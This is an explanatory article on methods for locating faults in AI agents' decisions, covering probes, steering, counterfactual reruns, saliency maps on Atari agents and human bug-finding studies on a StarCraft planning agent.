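# Explaining an AI agent's decisions to find the faults in its reasoning

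## What a fault in an agent's reasoning is, and what an explanation must show

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. Agents play video games, book travel, write software and run commands on computers. When an agent makes a bad decision, the people responsible for it usually want to know the cause, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause won't fix the fault. The cause is hard to find because most modern agents are neural networks, or contain one, and their behaviour comes from training, not from rules an engineer wrote down. Research on explaining agents' decisions borrows from software debugging, medical diagnosis and interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

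### The agent loop

Game-playing agents are the simplest to describe. The game is always in some state, such as a board position or the pixels on a screen. The agent picks an action, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, such as points. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) gives the standard definition of a policy π as a function from states to actions, a = π(s), which training adjusts to maximize the total reward. Some agents also look ahead. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), people looked for bugs in a strategy-game agent that ranks the available actions, predicts the state each would lead to and estimates how good that state is. A bad move can come from an error in the ranking, the prediction or the estimate.

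A language-model agent runs the same loop with text. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into parts. Perception turns a web page or a tool's output into tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. Memory carries the conversation and the earlier steps forward. Reasoning turns the memory m and the new observation x into an action, a = π(m, x), often through text that the model writes first. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and the agent compares the result with what it expected and replans if necessary. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, feeds it inputs and runs its tool calls. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and harness together.

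In an invented example, a user asks an agent for the cheapest direct flight from São Paulo to Lisbon on 3 May. The agent calls a search tool, which returns six flights over three days. The agent writes that it has found the cheapest direct flight that fits the request and books the one in the top row, which costs $610 and leaves at 00:20 on 4 May. The fourth row lists a direct flight on 3 May for $655.

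### Failures and faults

That booking is a failure. Khanna and colleagues take the word from software engineering, where it means visible behaviour that breaks the requirements. Nobody gives an agent a complete list of requirements, so they define a failure as a decision that the user can see and that falls short of that user's standards, even if the agent recovers later. Whether a decision is a failure therefore depends on who sets the standard, and test designers can set it badly. Anthropic describes a test, also about booking a flight, that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by using a loophole in the policy to find the user a better solution.

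A fault is the underlying cause of a failure, as a disease is the cause of a symptom. For an agent, Khanna and colleagues take the fault to be erroneous reasoning. Fault localisation means finding where the error lies, whether at a particular step, in the response to a particular part of the input, or in a particular component of the network. Their participants saw a display of the agent's predictions, so for them it meant finding the part of the display that exposed the error. Khanna and colleagues also caution that finding a fault may not be enough to fix it, which is true of diseases and software bugs alike.

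A fault in an agent's reasoning doesn't always cause a failure. An agent that always books the top row will often book the right flight, and the fault stays hidden until the rows change order. An agent can also fail when its reasoning has no fault. Natan and colleagues study agents whose policy picks one action but whose machinery carries out another. A failure may appear well after the step where it began. In a companion position paper, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal and colleagues separate surface-level failures, such as a malformed command, from trajectory-level ones, where an early wrong decision leads to several steps that run properly before the outcome goes wrong.

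So what went wrong with the flight? At least six stories fit the same log:

- The model registered the date, and the lower price outweighed it.
- The model books whatever is in the top row.
- The request was thousands of words back by then, and the date had stopped influencing the choice.
- The model treated 00:20 on 4 May as the night of 3 May.
- A message about an earlier trip, still in memory, mentioned 4 May.
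- The harness trimmed the conversation to save space, and the date never reached the model at the last step.

Natan and colleagues work in a tradition that defines a diagnosis as an assumption about which parts malfunctioned that is consistent with the observations. More than one diagnosis can fit this definition, and they note that several often do when observations are missing. The diagnoses also call for different remedies. Shuffling the rows would fix the top-row habit but not a trimmed conversation.

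### What the trace and the model's own account leave out

An investigator has four sources of evidence to work with: the trace, the model's own account, its activations, and reruns with something changed.

The trace is the complete record of a run, including tool calls, written reasoning and intermediate results. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome. An agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Traces are easy to collect and answer many questions, such as whether the agent ever saw a flight on 3 May, but they don't show which of the recorded events affected the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who labels a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside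 it. They cite a catalogue of agent failures whose compilers found that one of the listed failures, failed verification, is also frequent in successful runs.

The model's own account may be the reasoning it writes before it acts, or its answer when somebody asks afterwards why it acted that way. Either could be accurate, but a model can also produce a sensible reason by guessing from the text, as an outsider would. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an example in which any reader could have guessed what the model reported. Researchers had reported that a language model could write a sentence and then correctly state its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Other researchers then asked for a "crazy" sentence, and the model generally reported a high temperature across the whole range they tested. When they asked for a "factual" sentence,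 it generally reported a low temperature.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the model had some access to its own workings, but the review concludes that any such capacity is narrow and unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe themselves very consistently, but that the descriptions fit other models about as well. In the tasks that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined, a simple classifier that saw only the numerical encoding of the input did as well as the model's self-reports. If the flight agent says it "prioritised price", it may just be giving the reason most people would guess.

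### Activations, probes and steering

Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (28 in the model that Aghzal and colleagues studied). One part of each layer, attention, moves information between tokens. Another part transforms each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running total as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. In a game-playing network the input may be an image, but the later layers still work from the numbers computed up to that point. The drawback of activations is that they have no labels to show what they represent.

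A linear probe is the simplest way to read them. Suppose an investigator collects a few thousand past bookings, saves the activation h from just before each one, and marks each booking 1 if the flight was on the wrong day and 0 if it was not. The probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training picks w and b so that p is high for wrong-day bookings and low for the rest. In a toy example where h has only two entries, let h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82, so the probe flags a probable wrong-day booking.

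Investigators then test the probe on bookings it was not trained on. Precision is the share of flagged bookings that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong bookings that the probe flags. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong booking a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike precision and recall, AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging.

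A high probe score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The flight model might encode both dates, and even the mismatch between them, while the computation that picks a row uses none of this. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the error. If most wrong-day bookings in the training set were overnight flights, a detector of overnight flights would score well. And a sufficiently complicated probe can find patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, along with a control task in which the investigator trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) had already warned that it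 is not obvious what follows from a good probe score, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the gap between available information and used information as well established.

To find out whether the model uses the information, somebody has to change it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation and lets the run continue:

h' = h + αw

The direction w can be the probe's own weights, and α sets the strength and the sign. With α = −2, the toy activation becomes (−1, −2) and the probe's reading drops from 0.82 to about 0.03. This drop follows from the arithmetic alone and would happen even if no later layer used the direction, so the test is whether the booking changes. If the agent now tends to choose the flight on 3 May, the direction has some influence on the choice.

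Investigators can also subtract the whole component of h along w and see what the model can no longer do (amnesic probing), or copy activations from one run into another (activation patching). If nothing changes after a subtraction, that is weak evidence that the model wasn't using the information, since the network may hold it in more than one place. A change in behaviour can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction may fail on a different task or model, and that the added vector can disturb several things at once, so that the behaviour shifts for a reason the investigator didn't intend. They count successful steering as evidence of influence, but not as a full explanation of the mechanism.

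### Running it again with one thing changed

A rerun can change what the agent sees without changing the inside of the network. For example, we could move the flight on 3 May to the top row, keep every price the same, and run the last step fifty times. If the agent now nearly always books that flight, the result strongly supports the top-row explanation and weakens the price explanation. Deleting the old message about 4 May would test the memory explanation. Repeating the date just before the choice is less decisive, because if that fixed the error, the cause could equally be that the date had lost its influence or that the conversation had been trimmed. Each edit needs more than one run, because the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) turns this into a procedure that resamples a single step from the same model, runs forward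 from there, and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

Everything else has to stay the same, which is hard to ensure. For Pakhomov and Nijkamp, this includes the state of the environment and the hidden state of the running program, down to its position in any stream of random numbers. They tested this on 24 saved states from an agent benchmark with simulated tool failures, using a fixed policy in place of a model. Copies restored from identical snapshots agreed with one another in all 24 states, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the problem. But they differed from the original live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random stream. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, all 24 matched the live run.

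Some edits also create situations that would not occur in a real run. For example, if the agent has already paid for the wrong flight, a corrected conversation no longer matches the world the agent is acting in. Even a rerun without this problem shows only that the edited part affects the choice, not how the model gets from that part to the choice.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the computation behind the decision, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that human judgement can only measure plausibility, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also don't accept better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness. For example, a tool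 could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the explanations that look better would accompany the correct answers, but every highlight would still misstate what the model relied on. They worry most about a judge being given a convincing but false explanation while weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

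Interventions help because they test a prediction that could turn out to be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature that the researchers had linked to Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". This was only a correlation, and the feature might not have affected the answer. The researchers then suppressed the feature and put a California feature in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". They would have had little reason to expect that answer if the Texas label had been wrong.

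Even so, an intervention can be evidence that an internal state affects a model's outputs without settling how to describe that state. In another experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, researchers edited a description of a model's internal state, changing a reward for even numbers to a penalty. When they steered the model to match the edited description, its outputs changed. The researchers took the state to be a belief, but Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the task instructions, or a mere disposition towards certain outputs, would have responded in the same way.

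Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and task and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation that is simpler than the computation loses something, so there will always be an input on which it fails. The explanation "It loses track of the date" might hold up under every edit in long conversations with the flight agent but fail in short ones, where the choice depends on the top row.

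## Atari agents: does a map of what matters on the screen explain a move?

Before language-model agents became common, researchers who wanted to explain an agent's decisions often studied agents that played video games, especially games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. An agent's joystick moves alone don't show which parts of the screen it relies on. A saliency map is meant to identify them by marking the parts of an input that most affect a decision, usually with a coloured glow over the frame. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2021, though researchers were still testing saliency maps on game-playing agents in 2025.

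### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their maps by disturbing the frame and watching the output:

1. Run the network on the frame I and save π(I), its raw scores for the available actions. (The network's last step turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.)
2. Blur a small patch of the frame. The blur is strongest in the middle and fades outwards. Call the result I′.
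3. Run the network on I′, leaving the earlier frames as they were, and compute S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², which is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores.
4. Repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, stretch the grid of S values to the size of the screen, and add it to the frame as colour.

The frames measured 80 by 80 pixels, so one map takes about 256 extra runs of the network. Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are (2, 0.5, 0). Blurring the ball changes them to (1, 1.5, 0), so S = ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1 and the ball appears bright on the map. Blurring an empty corner changes them to (2, 0.4, 0), so S = 0.005 and the corner appears dark.

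Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur over a grey square because a square adds a colour and edges that the network may react to. A blurred ball is still roughly where it was, but its exact position is less certain. They also drew a second map for the part of the network that estimates how well the game is going.

### A planted hint and some ignored ghosts

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether the maps could expose an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move a strong expert agent would make, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got the same training with random values in those pixels. Both kinds reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The maps distinguished them in all three games tested by highlighting the hint pixels for the agents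 with real hints.

This is good evidence, since blurring the hint is itself a small experiment and the researchers knew that the hint gave the answer away. The maps also helped people who knew nothing about the set-up. When 31 students watched a hint-trained agent and a control agent play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy. After they saw the same videos with maps, 58.1% did. (A 124-person study of a strategy-game agent later tested saliency maps on people as well.)

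In their second debugging example, Greydanus and colleagues did not know the cause of the problem in advance. Several partly trained agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the maps showed little response to the ghosts or to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted corridors that Pac-Man had already cleared of dots, perhaps because these revealed Pac-Man's position. The researchers then noticed that the agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They concluded that the reward was too sparse for the agent to learn that ghosts are bad.

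That diagnosis is plausible and, if it's right, useful, because it points to something a developer can change. But they did not test it by adding a penalty, retraining the agent and checking whether it began to avoid ghosts. A dark patch over a ghost is also weaker evidence than a bright patch over a hint, because a blurred ghost leaves a smudge in the right place, and the network might respond to the smudge much as it would to the ghost.

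### From a glow to a claim that could be false

Untested explanations of this kind were common. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about how an agent behaves. These contained 46 claims. In 40 of them, the researchers went beyond where the agent was "looking" and proposed an explanation of its behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. One of those three experiments only collected saliency maps from more runs. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

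Atrey and colleagues proposed writing every claim that a saliency map explains an agent's behaviour in a fixed form: a set of objects X is salient, so the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The claim there becomes that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel through the wall, which results in it steering the ball there. If that is true, moving the tunnel should also move the highlighted area on the map.

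Atrey and colleagues tested such predictions by changing the state of the game. Blurring produces a picture that the game would never draw, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the agent normally plays. They instead used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object before the game draws the frame. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made three types of map for each altered state. The first was the blur map. The second used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. For the third, they hid whole objects and measured the change in the agent's estimates of how good each action is.

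They ran three tests:

- **The Breakout tunnel.** They slid the wall of bricks sideways, tunnel included. The glow on the tunnel weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The glow depended heavily on where the tunnel was.
- **The Amidar score.** The score display was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes altered the agent's results, to differing degrees, and the out-of-order scores hurt its play. The glow on the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ran from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically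 insignificant.
- **The Amidar enemies.** Enemies seemed to glow more when they came close, as they would if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies were weak and differed in sign, from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations were all within 0.07 of zero.

The results don't all count against the maps in the same way. In the score test, the map correctly marked the score as important, since tampering with the score changed how the agent played, but the map couldn't show how the agent used it. The enemy test mostly caught a human error, because viewers thought they saw a pattern that measurement did not confirm. The tunnel test measured where the glow went, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still aim at tunnels, but only on one side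 of the screen. The test does show that the original glow can't be used as evidence of a general skill.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. A map can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then have to test by other means. Their experiments covered two games and one training method, but the Ms. Pac-Man diagnosis is missing the same test.

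### Scrambling the network

A map might not even depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and drew a new map after each replacement. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change substantially. They also compared maps from a network trained on shuffled labels with maps from a normally trained one.

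Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture however many layers they randomised. Methods that roughly multiply the gradient by the image were also misleading, because the outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter with no trained model. Such a map looks right because edges tend to fall on objects, and people expect a classifier to use objects.

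Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the check to game-playing agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained agents on four games and tested five methods that make maps by disturbing the frame. Most of the maps changed when they scrambled the network. But the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer, which most directly affects the chosen action.

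Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula, which adds up the changes for all actions. In the toy example, suppose that blurring a patch changes the scores from (2, 0.5, 0) to (2, 0.5, −2). Then S = 2, twice the value for the ball, although the score for left hasn't changed and the agent still picks it. When they counted only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference.

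They also tested whether the brightest pixels in each saliency map mattered most to the network. They started with a frame of solid black or random noise, uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, 84 at a time, and measured how quickly the network's original output returned. No method did well on every version of this test. Maps made with black squares did well when the hidden pixels were black but poorly when they were noise. With the researchers' initial settings, randomly generated maps beat all five methods on one version of the test in two of the four games.

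The tests need care too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that the results of tests that hide parts of an image depend on the size of the hidden parts and on what replaces them. Failing a sanity check is a good reason to distrust a map for that task, but passing one shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

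### Later tests in altered games

Pong is a clear example of a fault that a map didn't reveal. Each player moves a paddle to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by copying the opponent's position. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) tested Pong agents that had high scores and maps that looked sensible. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, an agent failed even to catch the ball.

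They point out that a map shows which inputs are important but not why. If it highlights the opponent's paddle, the agent could be aiming away from the paddle or copying it. To address this, they used a different kind of agent, which first extracts named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and then uses them to choose an action. A person can read these quantities and delete one. Removing the opponent's position from the distance calculations forced the agent to rely on the ball.

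The most favourable recent evidence for saliency comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency on each object, averaged it over a fixed set of frames rather than inspecting single frames, and tracked how the averages changed during training. Their main saliency method works backward from the network's output, dividing it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

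Beylier and colleagues compared ten Breakout agents from each of four training algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the reward of the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell towards zero at points during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

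In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned nothing, the agents' saliency maps still placed some saliency on that ball. In 100 controlled trials that offered one ball or the other, the agents sometimes went for the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the agents' preferences. The main patterns in both games also appeared with three other ways of computing saliency, including blurring.

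Here the maps gave evidence of a weakness that was not visible in the scores, and an experiment confirmed it. The claim that some agents depend on the bricks was also more modest than the one about tunnels, because it didn't include an explanation of what the agents had learned to do with them. Still, the Breakout comparison is between two algorithms and two others that differ from them in more than saliency, so the evidence linking brick saliency to fragility comes from few independent cases. A person must also list the objects in advance, and a fault involving something not on the list could go unnoticed.

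### The smallest change that changes the move

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried a different kind of picture, which they call a counterfactual state. If an agent moves left, they show a frame that would make it move right but is otherwise as close as possible to the real one. If removing one alien is enough to change the move, the alien probably mattered, and the viewer also learns how it affected the move.

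Searching over raw pixels tends to produce odd-looking static, so Olson and colleagues searched among the agent's activations. They took the 256 numbers in the layer just before its output and trained a second network to compress them into a space where nearby points correspond to realistic activations. Starting from the point z₀ for the current frame, the search looks for a point z that minimises

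‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′))

where p(a′) is the probability that the agent takes the new action a′ at z. The first term keeps z close to the start, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely. A generator network then draws the frame. It receives the new action probabilities and a summary of the original frame, from which training has tried to remove anything that gives away the action. The generator therefore has to use the new probabilities to decide what to change.

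The procedure changes the agent's action by altering its activations, and another network then draws a picture of the result. The procedure does not show that picture to the agent to check that it makes the new move. Some pictures were plainly wrong. One from Seaquest, a submarine game, contained two submarines, and small objects such as bullets sometimes vanished. Thirty people rated how real Space Invaders frames looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The generated frames averaged 4.00 and the real ones 4.97.

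For the main study, Olson and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty Space Invaders agent by masking its own ship out of the frame, so it never saw where it was. After longer training, it scored about as well as a normal agent. Sixty people who weren't machine-learning experts watched both agents play and tried to say which one was malfunctioning. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again. Half of them saw counterfactual states, and the other half saw real frames, which the researchers picked from 25 million by finding the closest activation at which the agent made a different move.

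| | Picked the flawed agent, before | Picked the flawed agent, after | Named the fault, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in the counterfactual group had named the fault before seeing the explanations. The clue was that the ship never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactual states, because changing its position made no difference to an agent that couldn't see it. The real frames showed the game accurately, but they often differed from the original in many ways at once, and participants found them confusing. The fall from 63% to 47% in the group shown real frames was not statistically significant.

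This is better evidence than a survey of whether people like an explanation, because the researchers knew the right answer. But the task was easier than ordinary debugging, because participants knew that one agent was faulty and chose the blind spot from four options. They also saw a chart of their own earlier answers before the final question, and several said it influenced them. Olson and colleagues also trained the flawed agent's generator with twice their usual value for a setting that makes the changes more visible, so some of the contrast between the two agents may come from that setting.

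### Changing the actions that led to a failure

A counterfactual state may be one the agent could never have reached. A picture might show that a car would not have crashed in the left lane, even though another vehicle was blocking that lane all along. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) therefore changes the agent's recent actions instead of the frame. It goes back a few steps from a failure (five in a driving simulator) and searches for a different sequence of actions that avoids the failure.

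Each candidate sequence of actions must work in a replay of the same episode, with the other cars behaving as they did the first time. This requires control over random events, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp found hard to achieve. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly keeps the best candidates, then alters and recombines them. It favours sequences that change few actions, change them slightly, change the most recent ones, and still work when the random events differ. These aims conflict, so the user receives several options, such as braking or changing lanes.

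ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of 247 crashes, compared with 53% for the best of five simpler methods. Its sequences still avoided the crash about 85% of the time when the other cars behaved differently. In a second task, growing a tomato plant, it found a way to save all 62 plants that had died. But Gajcin and Dusparic report zero on the same measure of robustness for ACTER and every other method that found a solution, which suggests that the rescues depended on the original weather.

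A successful sequence shows that a different action would have prevented the failure. It doesn't show why the agent chose the action it took, because the search doesn't examine how the network chose. That may not matter to someone who wants to avoid the next crash, but a developer who wants to find the fault in the agent's reasoning needs to know it.

Gajcin and Dusparic also tested whether the sequences help people. Sixty participants studied ten crashes. One group saw which action to change and what to do instead, and the other saw only the action to change. On nine new crashes without explanations, the two groups found the responsible action about equally often (42.6% and 42.2%) and rarely worked out how to prevent the crash (17.0% and 18.5%). The group that saw the full sequences rated its explanations as more useful and reported significantly more confidence in its understanding of the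 agent, which Gajcin and Dusparic call worrying.

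## People looking for bugs in a strategy-game agent

Some game-playing agents plan by predicting what would happen after each possible action and rating the results. A player could check these intermediate steps, which a network that goes straight from the screen to a joystick move doesn't have. Researchers at Oregon State University displayed one planning agent's predictions and tested whether people could find the mistakes in them. The agent plays Tug of War, a game the group built inside the strategy game StarCraft II.

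### A decision laid out as a tree

Each player in Tug of War defends two bases, one in a top lane and one in a bottom lane. Before each 30-second wave, a player picks one lane and spends money on buildings there. Each building produces one soldier per wave, and the soldiers march down the lane and fight without further orders. Each of the three soldier types (marines, banelings and immortals) beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the owner of the weakest base loses.

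Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe how the agent decides what to buy:

1. One trained network ranks the possible purchases and keeps the 20 best for the agent and the 10 best replies for the opponent.
2. A second network, the transition model, predicts the state of the game one wave later for each of the 200 combinations.
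3. The agent repeats both steps from every predicted state, with 5 purchases and 3 replies. This gives up to 3,000 states two waves ahead.
4. A value function estimates the chance of winning from each of these states.
5. The agent assumes that the opponent will pick the most damaging reply, and chooses the purchase with the best worst case. This is the minimax rule.

Suppose the agent is choosing between marines and banelings, and the opponent has two possible replies. The estimated chances of winning are 0.7 and 0.4 with marines, and 0.6 and 0.5 with banelings. The worst case is 0.4 with marines and 0.5 with banelings, so the agent buys banelings. If a faulty prediction raised the 0.4 to 0.65, the agent would buy marines instead. If it raised the 0.7 to 0.9, the agent would still buy banelings.

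The display draws these states as a tree, with the current state at the root. Unlike a saliency map, the tree shows results that the agent used to choose its move, so it is faithful to the search. But it doesn't explain the networks, so a node can show that the transition model predicted something impossible, but not why. People can read the nodes only because the designers described the game to the agent in terms of soldiers, buildings and base health. Lam and colleagues expect this to be harder with agents that plan in their own numerical code.

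### What the agent's builders found

Three of the system's main programmers and two of its designers searched the trees together for about four hours. They chose games the agent had lost and focused on moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped sharply. Early moves were unhelpful because nearly every purchase had the same estimated value.

They found errors in both the predictions and the valuations. In one tree, a base was almost destroyed at wave 39 but healthier at wave 40, although bases can't heal. In another, the enemy had two immortals without any building that could produce them. In a third, the agent predicted the loss of its own base, then predicted another wave and gave itself some chance of winning. These are errors under the rules of the game, so we don't need to rely on the builders' judgement.

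A script can also check a clear rule. The team wrote one to look for rising base health in every tree from six lost games, and it detected the error shortly before the defeat in four of them. This is a good use of human inspection, because people can notice one strange case and then use a script to measure how common it is. But the team ran the script only on lost games, so the result doesn't show that the error contributes to losing. Lam and colleagues suggested more training on situations with badly damaged bases, but they did not test whether it would help. Unlike most users, the people looking for bugs had also built the agent.

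### A review procedure borrowed from the army

The U.S. Army devised After-Action Review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for people assessing an agent. They worried that without a fixed procedure, two people might reach different verdicts on the same agent just because they went about the job differently. Their version has seven steps:

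1. A facilitator explains the game and the rules of the assessment.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor says what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the game and describes what happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened, and studies the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor says whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and what they would change.
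7. At the end, the assessor sums up what went well, what went badly and what the agent could do differently.

The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 throughout the game. In a first study with 11 students, many said the procedure kept their thinking organised. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure whether the procedure helped them find more faults.

### Sixty-five players and ten bugs

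Khanna and colleagues compared the review procedure with a freer search. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI, and randomly assigned 33 to the procedure and 32 to the freer search. Everyone learned that the agent would lose, watched the same replay, and examined the same trees at two decision points, for 10 to 40 minutes each. The trees showed 5 of the 20 purchases: the best two, the middle one and the worst two.

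Both groups predicted the agent's next move before they saw it. The review group then had to say what the agent did, why it did it, and what they would change. They answered the same questions about every problem they reported, and could label each one. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The comparison group only described what had happened, and could mark and describe problems in any order.

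The researchers' answer key contained ten bugs. Five were impossible or inconsistent predictions:

- The top lane held 21 of the agent's marines, although it had only four buildings to produce them.
- A damaged base regained health.
- The enemy had two immortals when its only building could have produced just one.
- The enemy had an immortal but no building that could produce one.
- The number of marines in a lane differed between futures in which both players had done the same thing there.

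The other five were valuations that made no sense:

- A difference of one marine turned an almost certain win into an almost certain loss.
- The agent's base had no health left, but the agent still expected to win.
- The same mistake appeared at the other decision point, in one of three nearly identical futures.
- The enemy's base had no health left, but the agent expected to lose.
- The agent expected to win in the bottom lane without buying anything there.

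Participants earned one point for locating a bug and one for describing it, with half a point for a partial description. Recall is the share of available points a person earned, and precision compares the bugs found with the number of problems reported.

| | Review procedure | Free search |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

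The review group did better on every bug. Khanna and colleagues say that its members were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular one, but this figure is an average odds ratio (5.9), which is larger than the ratio of the probabilities. For example, if 30% of one group and 7% of another find a bug, the odds ratio is about 5.7, but the first group is only about four times as likely to find it. Average recall was still about three times as high in the review group, and precision was higher too, so the improvement didn't come from reporting indiscriminately.

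Since both groups saw the same trees, the difference must come from the procedure. We can't tell from the experiment which part of it helped, because the review group answered more questions, worked in a stricter order, wrote labels and spent significantly more time. People whose labels referred to game concepts, AI concepts or arithmetic tended to score higher, but people who are better at finding bugs may just write better labels.

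We also don't know how much the trees helped, since nobody worked without them. Even with the trees and the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the problems on the researchers' list. Some reports that counted against precision may have described real problems that the researchers hadn't listed.

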